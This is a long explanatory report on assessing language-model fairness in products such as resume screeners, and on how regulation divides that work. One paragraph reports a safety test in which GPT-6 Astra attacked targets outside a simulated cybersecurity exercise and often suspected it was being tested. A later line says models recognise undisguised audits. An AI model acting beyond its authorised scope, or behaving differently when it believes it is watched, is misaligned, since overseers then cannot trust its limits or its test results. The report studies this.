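Much of the recent bias work described in AI companies' system cards and model cards, which report how they tested a new model, concerns political views. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) calls political even-handedness "the lens through which we train and evaluate for bias". Anthropic trains Claude to have character traits that help it discuss opposing positions with equal depth and engagement. OpenAI has also tested for political bias, using its Model Spec as the standard, and reported a 30% reduction with GPT-5, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI says GPT‑5 cuts political bias*.

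Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, published in June, reports that the two models perform similarly to earlier ones on prompts about bias and integrity. Its bias and integrity section covers political even-handedness, BBQ and election integrity. Only BBQ compares social groups, and Guey and colleagues found that leading models already give its neutral answer almost every time. None of the three tests involves ranking job applicants, translating, or helping users who write in different dialects.

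OpenAI's September 2026 system card for GPT-6 Astra covers safe responses, resistance to manipulation, medical advice and factual errors, among other topics. Astra scored 64.7 on HealthBench Professional, a test of medical uses, compared with 60.5 for GPT-5.6 Sol. An average like this can rise even if the answers improve for only some patients, so it does not measure whether the model advises everyone equally well.

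At a White House meeting with other AI companies in July 2023, Google promised to discuss societal risks such as fairness and bias in reports on its most powerful new models. Fortune (2025) reported that the company later released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card. The promise did not specify a fairness test, and an employer could not learn from a general discussion of bias whether a model ranks applicants fairly.

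### Inferring the right standard from context

A model might avoid some of these problems if it could work out from each prompt which kind of fairness was appropriate. That would partly answer the objection that fairness depends on the application. One model can follow conflicting standards, as the pronoun test showed, and developers already train models to treat some groups differently. Astra, for example, has stricter limits on sexual content and dangerous activities when OpenAI knows or predicts that a user is under 18.

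But following a standard is easier than inferring one. For the same system card, the UK AI Security Institute tested whether Astra stays within its instructions in simulated cybersecurity tasks. The model attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention whether internet access was allowed, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, so its behaviour in real tasks may differ. The test did not measure fairness, but it suggests that even a very capable model can miss a limit that its user has left unstated.

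A deployer can reduce this risk by choosing a specific standard and stating it, because "be unbiased" does not specify whether the model should ignore religion or accommodate it. The deployer also has to check that the model follows the standard on real inputs, since adding realistic details to a prompt can bring out bias.

Even a clearly stated standard can depend on facts missing from the prompt. For example, a model that is given one loan application at a time has no record of how many people from each group it has already approved, so a bank that wants equal approval rates has to track the rates itself.

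## Why must fairness be assessed again when a product is built?

A bank can measure its own loan approval rates, but the model's provider could not have measured them beforehand, because they depend on the bank's customers and lending rules. Other things also change when a general model is built into a product, including the prompt, how the model is adapted, the software connected to it and the people who act on its output. The provider may also replace the model after the product is in use. Any of these changes can create, widen or reverse a gap between groups.

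### Realistic prompts

Tamkin and colleagues found that adding a few sentences to the prompt removed most of Claude 2's bias in hypothetical decisions, but their prompts were only a paragraph long. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested whether such instructions still work in prompts more like an employer's. They gave models real resumes from information technology workers, changed only the details that suggested race or gender, and asked whether to interview the candidate. Every prompt included one of four instructions against bias.

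In this simple form, the test found almost no bias. The researchers then added a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its public careers page. With details about Meta, Mistral Small's gap went from 2 percentage points to 11 points in favour of Black candidates. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. Whenever realistic details brought out a bias, it favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men.

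The size of the effect was hard to predict. The gap disappeared when the commercial models had to reason before answering, but it came back when they were also told to accept only candidates in the top 10%. Deleting the phrases on Meta's page about welcoming people from all backgrounds, which seemed a likely cause, left the bias about as large. The gap also depended on how the instruction against bias was worded, and it reached 15 points in the worst combination.

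Karvonen and Marks examined 63 resumes on which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when they changed the candidate's race or gender. None of the model's explanations mentioned either, so reading them would not have exposed the problem. Models were still biased when names were removed from resumes. They favoured members of alumni groups from Howard University and Morehouse College, which are historically Black, over members of similar groups from Georgetown and Emory.

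The researchers also tried a correction inside the model. At each layer, they found a direction $u$ (of length 1) along which representations differed between, for example, Black and white candidates. They then moved every representation $v$ to the midpoint $b$ between the two groups' average positions along $u$:

$$v' = v - \big(\langle v, u\rangle - b\big)\,u$$

If the averages are 1 and 5, every representation is moved to the midpoint, 3. Setting the position to zero instead, as Sent-debias does, left the Gemma 3 models unable to give valid answers. The midpoint version brought every gap in the realistic tests below 2.5 points, including the one between colleges, and lowered scores on a test of general knowledge by 0.1 to 3.7 points.

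Karvonen and Marks found the directions using short synthetic prompts, so their correction carried over to the application even though it was made without the application's data. But the correction requires access to the model's internals, which customers of commercial models usually lack, and someone who ran only the simple test would have seen no reason to apply it. Even the realistic prompts usually left out detailed job descriptions, so an employer's own prompt could still produce different results.

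### Thresholds and confidence

A model's score affects a job applicant only when somebody applies a rule to it, such as a cut-off for interviews. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) compared groups by their impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by a reference group's. The ratios for race and gender were close to 1 at the lowest cut-off. There was some evidence of disparities at higher cut-offs, but the estimates were imprecise.

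Measures of fairness can change with the cut-off a product uses. Suppose the scores of two groups follow bell curves of the same width, and group A's average is a fifth of a standard deviation higher. A cut-off that admits 50% of group B admits 58% of group A, for an impact ratio of 0.86. A stricter cut-off that admits 10% of group B admits 14% of group A, for a ratio of 0.72. The stricter cut-off halves the gap, from 8 percentage points to 4, but makes the ratio worse. A provider can't report either the gap or the ratio without knowing the cut-off.

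Software that acts on a language model's top answer can magnify a mild preference, because a probability of 51% leads to the same action as one of 99%. Havinga (2026), in *When the Top Answer Decides*, studied this effect in "decision models", language models that return a probability for each of a fixed set of answers so that software can act on the top one. When Cloudflare's clef-flash had to guess a child's gender from phrases that gave no clue, its average probability for "girl" over "boy" was 59%, but 89% of its top answers that named one or the other were "girl".

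The makers of these models recommend acting only on confident answers. For $k$ options and a top probability of $p$, they define confidence as

$$\frac{kp-1}{k-1}$$

which is 0 if all options are equally likely and 1 if the model is certain. With three options, a minimum confidence of 0.5 requires a probability of at least two thirds. Havinga applied this minimum to 570 BBQ questions about gender that gave too little information to answer. IBM's granite-switch named a person in 347 of them, and 76% of those answers fit a stereotype. Only 212 answers passed the minimum, but 85% of them fit a stereotype. The rule had removed about three fifths of the answers that went against stereotypes and only a third of those that fit them. A deployer would see fewer unjustified answers overall, but a more lopsided set among those that remained.

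The effects were small in yes-or-no decisions about matters such as loans and visas. Five of the six models in the main comparison favoured women, but changing a man to a woman changed only 1% to 3.5% of top answers. Both answers were confident enough to be accepted without human review in only one of the pairs where the answer changed. A deployer that sends uncertain cases to a human would therefore avoid nearly all opposite automatic decisions, though a man and an otherwise identical woman could still be treated differently, with one case decided automatically and the other sent to a human.

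How software reads an answer also matters. On the ambiguous questions, granite-switch named a person 61% of the time through its decision interface and 9% of the time through its ordinary text interface.

### Balanced tests and real populations

Even ordinary differences between a test set and real applicants can hide a gap between groups, not just the extreme cases that some theorems about changing populations rely on. In *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) noticed that several favourable studies of language models had used test sets with equal numbers of people from each group and with each outcome. They repeated such tests on the Adult income data, then used random samples that kept the natural imbalances. Averaged over eight ways of reducing bias, the gap in selection rates was 138% larger in the random samples, and the gap in true positive rates 50% larger.

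Fairness must be assessed again partly because balancing the outcomes in a test set makes the groups' base rates equal, and in use they may not be. For example, a screener might select 80% of qualified people and 10% of unqualified people in both group A and group B. On a balanced test set, where half of each group is qualified, it selects 45% of each group. If 60% of group A and 30% of group B are qualified, the same screener selects 52% of A and 31% of B. It treats individuals the same way as before, but an employer that expected equal selection rates now has a gap of 21 points.

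Base rates alone can't explain the larger gap in true positive rates. Random samples contain fewer people from small groups, which makes the estimates noisier. Because Li and colleagues ignored the direction of each gap, this noise tends to inflate the average gap. Their result is a good reason to test on the real mix of people, but the true increase in unfairness may be smaller than those percentages.

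### Different ways of adapting one model

In content moderation, a model's fairness can depend on how a developer adapts it. *Inducing Group Fairness in Prompt-Based Language Model Decisions* (2024), from Google researchers, compared two ways of using the model PaLM 2 S to classify toxic comments. One version asked the model whether a comment was toxic. It wrongly flagged harmless comments in the Muslim group 89% more often than those in the Christian group, and comments in the Jewish group 48% more often. The other version trained a small classifier on the model's representations. It was better at recognising toxicity, but the gaps in false positives were larger, at 124% for the Muslim group and 71% for the Jewish group.

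Adding a request to be fair did little to make the prompted classifier fairer, even when the request named the religion concerned. False positive rates for the Muslim and Jewish groups remained about 40% higher than for the Christian group, and the prompts that reduced the gap also made the classifier less accurate. Like a model that assesses loans one at a time, the classifier has no access to the overall rates. A correction to the classifier's outputs, fitted on labelled comments, worked better. It also helped when the researchers transferred it to the larger PaLM 2 L, though accuracy fell more.

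Adding examples to a prompt can greatly narrow or widen the gap between groups in a model's predictions. Li and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini to predict reoffending from the COMPAS data. With no examples, the rates of favourable predictions for the two racial groups differed by 61 percentage points. With 16 examples chosen by a search for fair and accurate combinations, the difference was 11 points. When they asked the model to predict credit card default, adding 16 random examples increased the gap between age groups from 2 points to 10.

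Fine-tuning on all the training data was substantially better than giving examples in the prompt, but it was never significantly fairer than conventional machine learning with bias reduction. Across six tasks, the conventional methods were more accurate than prompted GPT-4o-mini, and their gaps in selection rates were 48% smaller on average. For predictions from tables like these, a deployer may do better without a language model.

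Two runs of the same fine-tuning procedure can also differ in fairness. In *Your fairness may vary*, Baldini, Wei and colleagues (2021) trained language models to recognise toxic text, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting weights of the final layers and the order of the training examples. For one model, DeBERTa-large, balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on toxic and harmless text) stayed between 79% and 80% across runs, but the equalized odds gap between texts that did and did not mention religion ranged from 11 to 30 points. A developer who chose a version by accuracy alone could have picked one with a large gap without knowing it. The models are old and the dataset was small, and on a larger dataset the variation was closer to 5 points. The study still gives a reason to test the exact version that will go into the product.

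### Fair parts in an unfair system

Products often pass people through several automated steps, and Dwork and Ilvento (2018), in *Fairness Under Composition*, proved that steps which are fair separately can be unfair together. Suppose a resume screener and an automated interview each pass half of group A and half of group B, and an applicant must pass both. In group A, the same people pass both steps. In group B, passing one says nothing about passing the other. Then

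$$P(\text{A passes both}) = 0.5 \times 1 = 50\%, \qquad P(\text{B passes both}) = 0.5 \times 0.5 = 25\%$$

This could happen if both steps measure ability well in group A but are little better than coin tosses for group B. Testing each step separately on all applicants would show perfect parity, but the whole process would have an impact ratio of 0.5. Testing the interview only on people who had passed the screener would reveal the problem, because the interview would pass everyone from group A but only half of those from group B.

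Steps can also interfere with each other when they compete for the same person. In an example from Dwork and Ilvento, an advertiser of jobs and an advertiser of household goods both bid for one space on a web page. Suppose the job advertiser bids for each qualified person 60% of the time. The other advertiser bids for new mothers 50% of the time and for other people 10% of the time, and it always wins when both bid. The job advertisement then reaches 30% of qualified new mothers ($0.5 \times 0.6$) and 54% of other qualified people ($0.9 \times 0.6$), even though the job advertiser bids for both groups at the same rate.

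If the job advertiser notices that it reaches too few women, the obvious fix is to bid more for women in general. This can hide the problem, because the advertiser may reach more women without children and still miss mothers. The totals for men and women would then match. An employer may have no record of who is a parent, so it could not find this gap in its own data.

Whether two groups pass a test at equal rates can depend on how many attempts people get. Suppose everyone in group B has a 75% chance of passing, while half of group A always pass and the other half have a 50% chance. Both groups have a 75% pass rate on a single attempt. If people may try twice and need only one success, the rate rises to 94% in B and 88% in A.

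*Individual Fairness in Pipelines* (2020) adds that a later stage can change its standards depending on who is left, and that someone who wanted to discriminate could use this to get past a simple audit. Both works also describe ways to combine steps safely. When two advertisers compete, for example, a platform can randomly choose which one considers a person, then apply only that advertiser's fair rule. Neither system has to be retrained, but both advertisers reach fewer people.

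### What reviewers do with recommendations

According to a survey cited in the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025), 80% of organisations using AI hiring tools do not reject anyone without human review. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) tested whether reviewers correct a biased tool. They recruited 528 people online and gave each four minutes per vacancy to choose three of five candidates. Two candidates were white, two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, and all four had similar qualifications. The fifth was clearly unsuitable, so a sensible choice had to include two people from one racial group and one from the other.

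For high-status jobs, participants without recommendations chose mostly white candidates 49% of the time. This rose to 90% when a simulated AI recommended only white candidates, and fell to 9% when it recommended only non-white candidates. With a milder bias, copied from real models, the AI favoured white candidates in 74% of cases and participants did so in 75%. The recommendations influenced even participants who rated them as poor. Participants who first took a test of unconscious racial associations selected candidates who went against stereotypes about 13% more often, but no individual comparison was statistically significant.

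Following the AI had no downside for participants in this experiment, since the candidates were equally good and no real job was at stake. Professional recruiters with more time might behave differently. In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, Kaya and Bogers (2026) found signs of this in 27 months of data from Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal. Its recruiters see a list of recommended candidates for each vacancy, with names, photos and genders hidden, and can also search the database themselves.

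The researchers measured the ratio of women's chances of selection to men's. If recruiters had contacted only the top recommendations, the ratio would have been 0.70. When they ignored the recommendations and searched for themselves, it was 0.81, and when they looked at the recommendations first, it was 0.85. In that last case, the ratio was 0.79 among the candidates they took from the list and 0.88 among those they found afterwards.

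The recruiters chose when to look at the list, so the vacancies in the two conditions may have differed. Jobindex also does not know who was hired. Because the ratios cover everyone with a CV online, including people unsuited to the vacancy, a value below 1 does not prove discrimination. Still, the two studies together show why we can infer little about a system's fairness from the phrase "with human oversight". Reviewers copied the bias almost exactly when they had to choose quickly from a short list, and seem to have reduced it when they could look further.

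### Changes after launch

A product can become fairer or less fair after launch even if the deployer does nothing. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave 14 models 24,024 pairs of applications for real American job postings. The applications in each pair differed only in whether the name was typical of Black or white people. GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, favoured white names by 2.1 points, more than the 1.6 points found in a large field experiment with human employers. None of the 13 later models significantly favoured white names, and nine favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points.

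If an employer had moved from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4o mini, a 2.1-point advantage for white names would have become a 0.6-point advantage for Black names. With GPT-5.4 mini, the difference would have been too small to detect. A correction designed for the oldest model would have made the next one's bias worse. Gao and colleagues suspect that changes in post-training caused the reversal, but they did not test this. One model from 2023 is also too few to establish how that generation behaved.

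Deployers do not always choose when their model is updated. Havinga reports that customers who called the decision model Jev as "jev-latest" were moved from version 1.13 to 1.14 without changing their code. When guessing a child's gender without any clue, version 1.13 answered "non-binary" 66% of the time, compared with 47% for version 1.14.

The population can change too. Jobindex did not retrain its recommender during the study, but the ratio for its top recommendations rose by about 0.002 a month. Kaya and Bogers suggest that the mix of people in the database had changed. The ratio moved towards parity, but it could just as easily have moved away from it.

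### Assessing a resume screener

Suppose an employer uses a language model to score resumes, and recruiters then read the highest-scoring ones and decide whom to interview. The main harm to look for is qualified people missing out on interviews because of their group. Another is the model misjudging applicants who write in a dialect or a second language. The employer should list the groups that these harms could affect, including combinations such as older women. The list should also include groups that the employer's records don't identify. For example, if the employer doesn't know which applicants are parents, it can't compare their selection rates, but it can add a career break to some test resumes and see whether their scores change.

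The employer must also choose a criterion before it sees any results, or it could pick whichever one makes the screener look best. Suppose it decides that qualified applicants should have the same chance of an interview whatever their group, which means equal true positive rates. It also tracks the impact ratio, which can serve as an early warning because the employer can calculate it without knowing who is qualified.

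Before launch, the employer can test the product on pairs of resumes that differ only in signs of group membership. *HALF* (2025), for example, matches 500 real job postings and resumes from a technology recruitment site, removes demographic details from the resumes, and makes six more versions of each by adding phrases such as "Arab female". An employer should use its own vacancies and its full prompt. It should also use subtler signs than these, because Vohra and Ravikiran found that models recognise undisguised audits nearly every time.

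Paired tests are precise because both applications in a pair have the same merits. In the test of GPT-3.5 Turbo, only the white name got through in 953 pairs and only the Black name in 443, so the gap was

$$\frac{953 - 443}{24{,}024} = 2.1 \text{ points}$$

with a margin of error of only about 0.3 points. But a paired test shows only whether the altered detail affects the decision. It does not show how the groups fare in practice, because their real resumes differ in many other ways.

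The employer therefore needs to run the whole system, recruiters included, on its real applicants. Say the system selects 20% of 1,000 applicants from group A and 15% of 1,000 from group B. The impact ratio is $15/20 = 0.75$ and the gap is 5 points. For $n$ applicants per group and selection rates $p_A$ and $p_B$, the usual 95% margin of error for the gap is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p_A(1-p_A)}{n} + \frac{p_B(1-p_B)}{n}}$$

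which comes to 3.3 points. The true gap is therefore probably between 1.7 and 8.3 points, and chance is an unlikely explanation for all of it. With only 100 applicants per group and the same rates, the margin is 10.5 points. The data would then be compatible with a large advantage for group A or a moderate one for group B, so the test could not settle the matter.

| Applicants per group | Gap in selection rates | Impact ratio | 95% range for the ratio |
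|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 ± 10.5 points | 0.75 | 0.41 to 1.38 |
| 1,000 | 5 ± 3.3 points | 0.75 | 0.62 to 0.91 |
| 10,000 | 5 ± 1.1 points | 0.75 | 0.71 to 0.80 |

An American rule of thumb treats an impact ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, but Kaya and Bogers caution that the rule may not suit other countries. The table shows that even with 1,000 applicants per group, an employer can't tell whether the true ratio is above or below 0.8. That would take about 9,000 per group if the observed ratio stayed at 0.75. A small employer will rarely have that many applicants, and should not treat an inconclusive result as evidence of fairness. It can combine several months of data, rely more on paired tests, or ask its supplier to pool results from similar customers.

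A gap in selection rates also doesn't show whether the employer has met its own criterion. Suppose 40% of group A and 30% of group B are qualified. If the system selects half of the qualified people in each group and nobody else, it produces these rates of 20% and 15% with equal true positive rates. If 40% of both groups are qualified and the system still selects only qualified people, the same rates mean that a qualified person has a 50% chance of selection in A and 37.5% in B. To tell these cases apart, the employer needs judgments of rejected applicants as well as selected ones. It could get them by asking experienced recruiters to judge a random sample of all applications without seeing the scores.

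Combined results for all vacancies can hide differences between jobs. At Jobindex, women were over-represented among the people contacted in 13 of 87 job categories and under-represented in the rest. But the more groups and jobs an employer checks, the more gaps will appear by chance. In 20 independent comparisons with no real differences, an average of one will look significant at the 5% level. The employer should treat unexpected gaps as tentative and check whether they recur among new applicants.

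After launch, the organization running the product should keep recording who passes each stage, along with the model version, prompt and cut-off in use. Without those records, it could notice a new gap between groups but have no way to find the cause.

### When to test again

The employer should repeat the assessment after any of these changes:

- a new model or model version, including one that arrives behind an unchanged name;
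- a different prompt, set of examples or output format, or another round of fine-tuning, even on the same data;
- a new cut-off or confidence rule, or a large change in the number of vacancies;
- a new occupation, country, language or source of applicants;
- another automated step before or after the screener;
- a change in what reviewers see, how much time they have or whether they can look beyond the recommendations;
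- a run of complaints, or a shift in the monitored selection rates.

The employer can run a fixed set of paired resumes after every edit to the prompt and save the full assessment for larger changes or surprising results. It should update the set from time to time, because a prompt adjusted until it passes on one set of resumes may fail on others.

Upstream results can make this work cheaper and better focused. They can suggest which occupations to check first and reveal weaknesses that the employer's own test should cover. For example, if a provider reports that its model misreads a dialect, the employer knows to include resumes and cover letters in that dialect. A serious defect can also rule out a model before anyone spends money on building with it.

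A provider can help deployers by publishing its test cases, the size of each group and the exact prompts and model version it tested, so that they can rerun the tests with their own settings. It can also give notice of updates and keep old versions available long enough for deployers to compare them with the new ones.

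## Who has to check fairness, and at which stage?

A provider can publish its test cases and announce its updates, but it doesn't have to unless a law or contract requires it. It has the training data, the weights and the results of its own tests, but it may not know that a customer is using the model to shortlist nurses. The employer knows the job, the applicants and the cut-off, but usually can't inspect the training data or change the weights. Often a separate vendor builds a resume screener on the general model and sells it to many employers. If the screener passes over qualified women, the provider, the vendor and the employer can blame one another, and none of them has all the information needed to find the cause.

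### Disclosure by providers, testing by deployers

In *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI*, Raman, Shen and colleagues (2025) propose that providers should mainly disclose information and support research, while deployers should test for fairness in context. They reject uniform requirements on a general model's outputs, such as a rule that no group's selection rate may fall below 80% of another's.

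One reason is that researchers don't yet understand how a provider's choices affect fairness in later products. Another is that one job may need an ability that would do harm in another. For example, a language model can help find clauses in old property deeds that barred people of certain races from owning or living in a home. A model altered to avoid racist language might no longer be able to find them.

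Raman and colleagues still want providers to correct obvious faults, such as a dataset in which every depiction of a group is offensive. They also want providers to study which biases survive fine-tuning, and to disclose who uses their models and in which fields. If one model influences ten employers to reject the same person, the rejections may look independent, and an auditor who examined each employer separately would miss the connection. But Raman and colleagues don't ask providers to reveal their training data or fine-tuning methods, because companies often treat these as secrets and researchers can't yet say reliably what such details imply for fairness.

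Deployers would disclose what their systems are for and how they use personal information, such as a user's past conversations. They would also collect data on users' social groups, with safeguards, because a list of non-citizens or gay people could endanger the people on it. They would test before and after launch, with real and artificial data, using their own staff and outsiders. Each kind of test misses some problems. For example, users can report an insult, but they have nothing obvious to report when a system routinely leaves a group out of its answers. Outside auditors might find the omission in records of past use.

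General bias tests are only weakly linked to behaviour in applications, so a model could pass a required test and still be unfair in hiring. This supports the objection to uniform output rules, but it isn't a reason against requiring providers to run tests and publish the results, whatever they show. The property deeds example is also a better argument against deleting a model's knowledge than against post-training, which can leave that knowledge in place.

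### The case for stronger upstream duties

A deployer cannot fix some faults, such as gaps in the training corpus or anything that requires changing a closed model. A provider could also test once for a weakness that a thousand employers would otherwise each have to find, and it would probably have more data than any of them.

*Position* (Vladimirova, Franceschi and Issenhuth, 2026) summarises and then argues against the view that the most effective fairness rules would be those on data and training. On this view, unfairness starts with skewed and poorly documented web data and with choices in post-training, such as who rates the model's answers.

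Such rules don't need one definition of fairness for every use. A government could require providers to measure how well each new version understands the main dialects of the languages it supports, and to publish the results. A required score on a test of stereotypes would be much harder to justify, since a provider could meet it with a correction as crude as the blocklist that removed so much harmless text. Raman and colleagues also warn that heavy compliance costs favour the largest companies. Duties to test, disclose and give access are therefore easier to justify than a duty to reach a particular score.

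### Fairness Cards

Published results are of little use to a deployer that can't tell how the provider obtained them. Vladimirova, Franceschi and Issenhuth, who work at the advertising company Criteo, showed this by having a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, write 3,200 texts about Christian and Muslim men and women in four occupations. They then counted the texts that contained stereotyped keywords. In the worst-scoring of the four groups, the rate was 4% for personnel memos, 6.5% for descriptions of job applicants, 13% for notes on workplace incidents and 23% for stories. An auditor with a 5% limit would pass the model only if it tested memos. Even with the same prompts, the worst group's rate varied from 9.4% to 12.5% depending on the random seed.

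A keyword count is a crude measure, and the study covers only one model. Stories and memos are also different uses, so part of the gap may reflect a real difference in behaviour. If so, that is a reason for deployers to run their own tests and for providers to describe theirs.

Vladimirova and colleagues propose a standard report, the Fairness Card, to accompany any model release, product release or research claim of improved fairness. It has eight required parts:

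- the version of the model and system;
- the intended use;
- the harms considered;
- the groups compared, including combinations such as Muslim women;
- the test procedure, including the prompts, the number of samples and the treatment of refusals;
- the measures and pass marks;
- any corrections and their side effects;
- the plan for monitoring after release.

For a commercial product, the card must cover the whole system that users meet, including its instructions and safety filters.

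Vladimirova and colleagues answer five objections. One is that the problem lies in data and training, to which they reply that without comparable tests, nobody can tell whether better data helped. Two others are that a standard form could become a box-ticking exercise and that fairness varies too much between settings for a common standard. They respond that the card standardises what people disclose but leaves open what counts as fair, and that variation between settings makes it more important to know where a result came from.

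They also doubt that better alignment alone will make models fair. Training can raise average helpfulness while the worst-served group falls further behind, and a safety filter can refuse some groups' requests more often than others'. An audit that discards refusals would miss that difference. The last objection is that all tests of generated text are sensitive to prompts, so fairness needs no special treatment. They reply that fairness tests compare groups, so a small change in procedure can turn a finding of equality into one of inequality.

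The card's main weakness is that a company can fill in every part and still choose flattering prompts, as its inventors acknowledge. They add that the card doesn't directly address the unfair allocation of jobs or credit and can't fully make up for a provider that changes its model without explanation.

### How the law divides the work

Some laws regulate the general model, others the product built on it, and others the decision about a person.

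| Rule | What it attaches to | Who must act | Repeated fairness testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Model | Provider | No, but documentation must stay up to date |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems (from December 2027) | Product with an intended use | Mainly the product's supplier | Yes, within continuous risk management, at no fixed interval |
| New York City Local Law 144 | Product used in hiring or promotion | Employer or employment agency | Yes, an audit no more than a year old |
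| Colorado Senate Bill 26-189 (from January 2027) | Decision that a product materially influences | Developer and deployer | No |
| US employment discrimination law | Decision | Employer, and possibly its vendor | No, but an unfair result can lead to a lawsuit |

### The European Union

The AI Act's duties for providers of general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says these providers must keep technical documentation for the authorities and give information to companies that build on their models. The Act lists what each must cover, and neither list requires a fairness test. The list for the authorities includes any methods the provider used to detect identifiable biases. The list for customers covers the origin and curation of the training data but not those methods, though providers must also tell customers enough to understand the model's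 capabilities and limitations.

The EU AI Act classes resume screeners and credit-scoring tools, among other products, as high-risk. Their suppliers must examine the data they use for biases likely to cause illegal discrimination, and take steps to detect, prevent and reduce them. The data must also be sufficiently representative "in view of the intended purpose" (Davenport, 2025, *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act*). A general model has no single purpose against which to judge representativeness. If a vendor builds a screener just by writing a prompt, it is less clear how far it must investigate a training corpus it has never seen. For systems that involve no training, the rules on data cover only the test data.

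Deployers of high-risk products have lighter duties. They must follow the supplier's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, and monitor how it works. Public bodies and some private deployers, such as banks that score borrowers, must also assess the effects on fundamental rights before first use. An ordinary private employer doesn't have to make this assessment, and the Act doesn't explicitly require it to test a screener for bias on its own applicants.

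But a deployer takes on the supplier's duties under the European Commission's *Article 25* if it puts its own name on a high-risk product, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. An employer would do the last of these by using a general chatbot to rank job applicants. The chatbot's maker must then provide technical documentation, known limitations and access for testing, unless it has clearly specified that customers must not turn the system into a high-risk one. In that case, the employer has all the supplier's duties but no right under this provision to the information it needs to meet them.

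A vendor that builds its screener on a licensed model is in a better position. The vendor and the model's provider must agree in writing on what information and technical access the vendor will get. This requirement has no similar opt-out, and its exemption for open-source components does not cover general-purpose models.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also called the Digital Omnibus on AI, added detail to these duties of cooperation but postponed the rules for high-risk products. The rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, including resume screeners, and from 2 August 2028 to those covered through product-safety law, such as some medical devices. Products already on the market by the relevant date are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards. A vendor that launches a screener in November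 2027 and doesn't significantly change its design could avoid the rules for years. Existing systems intended for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply.

The same regulation makes some tests easier to run. Testing for racial or religious bias often requires data that EU privacy law normally bars organisations from processing. Deployers may now use such data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, but only if artificial or anonymised data would not be enough. They can't share it with other parties, which could stop small employers from pooling applicant records to get a large enough sample. Under the regulation, this permission creates no obligation to test.

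### New York City and Colorado

Under New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, an employer may use an automated hiring or promotion tool only if an independent auditor has examined it within the past year. The auditor compares selection or scoring rates by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of these, and the employer must publish a summary. The law sets no minimum impact ratio and does not require the audit to cover age or disability.

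An annual audit can miss changes during the year, such as a new prompt or model version. An employer that has never used the tool may also rely on an audit of other employers' applicants, who may differ from its own. And the city's rules apply only when the tool's output is the sole basis for a decision, outweighs every other criterion or overrides other conclusions. Raman and colleagues criticise this exemption for systems with human oversight, because such oversight often fails to prevent bias. One example is the reviewers who copied a simulated AI's racial preferences when choosing candidates.

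Colorado has moved away from compulsory testing. Its 2024 AI Act would have required deployers of high-risk systems to assess them every year, but the state replaced it in May 2026, before it took effect. According to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026), the new law drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination. It also drops the required impact assessments, according to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026).

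The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027 in areas such as employment, lending and housing. Developers must tell deployers about a product's intended uses, known limitations and material updates. Deployers must tell people that they use the product, and must explain its role within 30 days of an adverse decision. On request, they must also offer, as far as is commercially reasonable, a review by a trained person who does not simply default to the system's output. Such a review can correct one person's rejection, but it won't reveal whether the system selects fewer qualified people from one group, and the law doesn't require anyone to check for this.

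If a decision leads to a discrimination suit, the court divides fault between developer and deployer. The developer is liable only for uses it intended, advertised or agreed to, and neither company can generally shift liability for its own conduct to the other by contract. The law does not cover general chatbots if nobody has marketed them or set them up for these decisions and their usage policy forbids that use. As in the EU, a provider therefore has a reason to prohibit high-stakes uses in its policy, whether or not customers comply.

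The law may still face challenges. A pending suit by the AI company xAI could delay it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (May 2026). The federal government has also ordered the creation of a task force to challenge state AI laws, according to Skadden's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act* (2026).

### Workday and federal policy on disparate impact

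American discrimination law can apply to a vendor even where no AI law does. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the software company Workday in 2023 after more than 100 unsuccessful applications to employers that used its hiring platform. Workday argued that it was not the employer. In July 2024, a federal judge in California allowed much of the case to proceed on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent, because the employers had allegedly delegated to its software some of the work of rejecting and recommending candidates. In May 2025, the judge let other applicants aged 40 and over join the age discrimination claim, but neither ruling decided whether the software discriminated.

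The agency theory concerns a vendor whose product takes part in hiring. It would be harder to apply to the provider of a general model that the vendor licensed, since the provider may not know that anyone is using the model to assess applicants.

The case relies on disparate impact, the principle that a practice can be illegal if it disadvantages a protected group without adequate justification, even if nobody intended it to. This matters for language models because they can become biased without anyone wanting them to. In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact liability. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces employment discrimination law, then told its staff to close complaints based only on disparate impact by the end of September. In December 2025, the Justice Department repealed its own disparate-impact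 rules for organisations that receive federal funds.

These actions did not repeal the employment statutes, so applicants can still sue, as Mobley did. But they have to find the evidence themselves, and a rejected applicant can't see how the system treated everyone else. The policy also gives employers less reason to compare selection rates across groups. Employers still have a reason to run tests with paired resumes, because treating otherwise identical people differently by race can still count as intentional discrimination. But those tests miss gaps in selection rates that come from other differences between real applicants, and federal agencies have largely stopped looking for such gaps.
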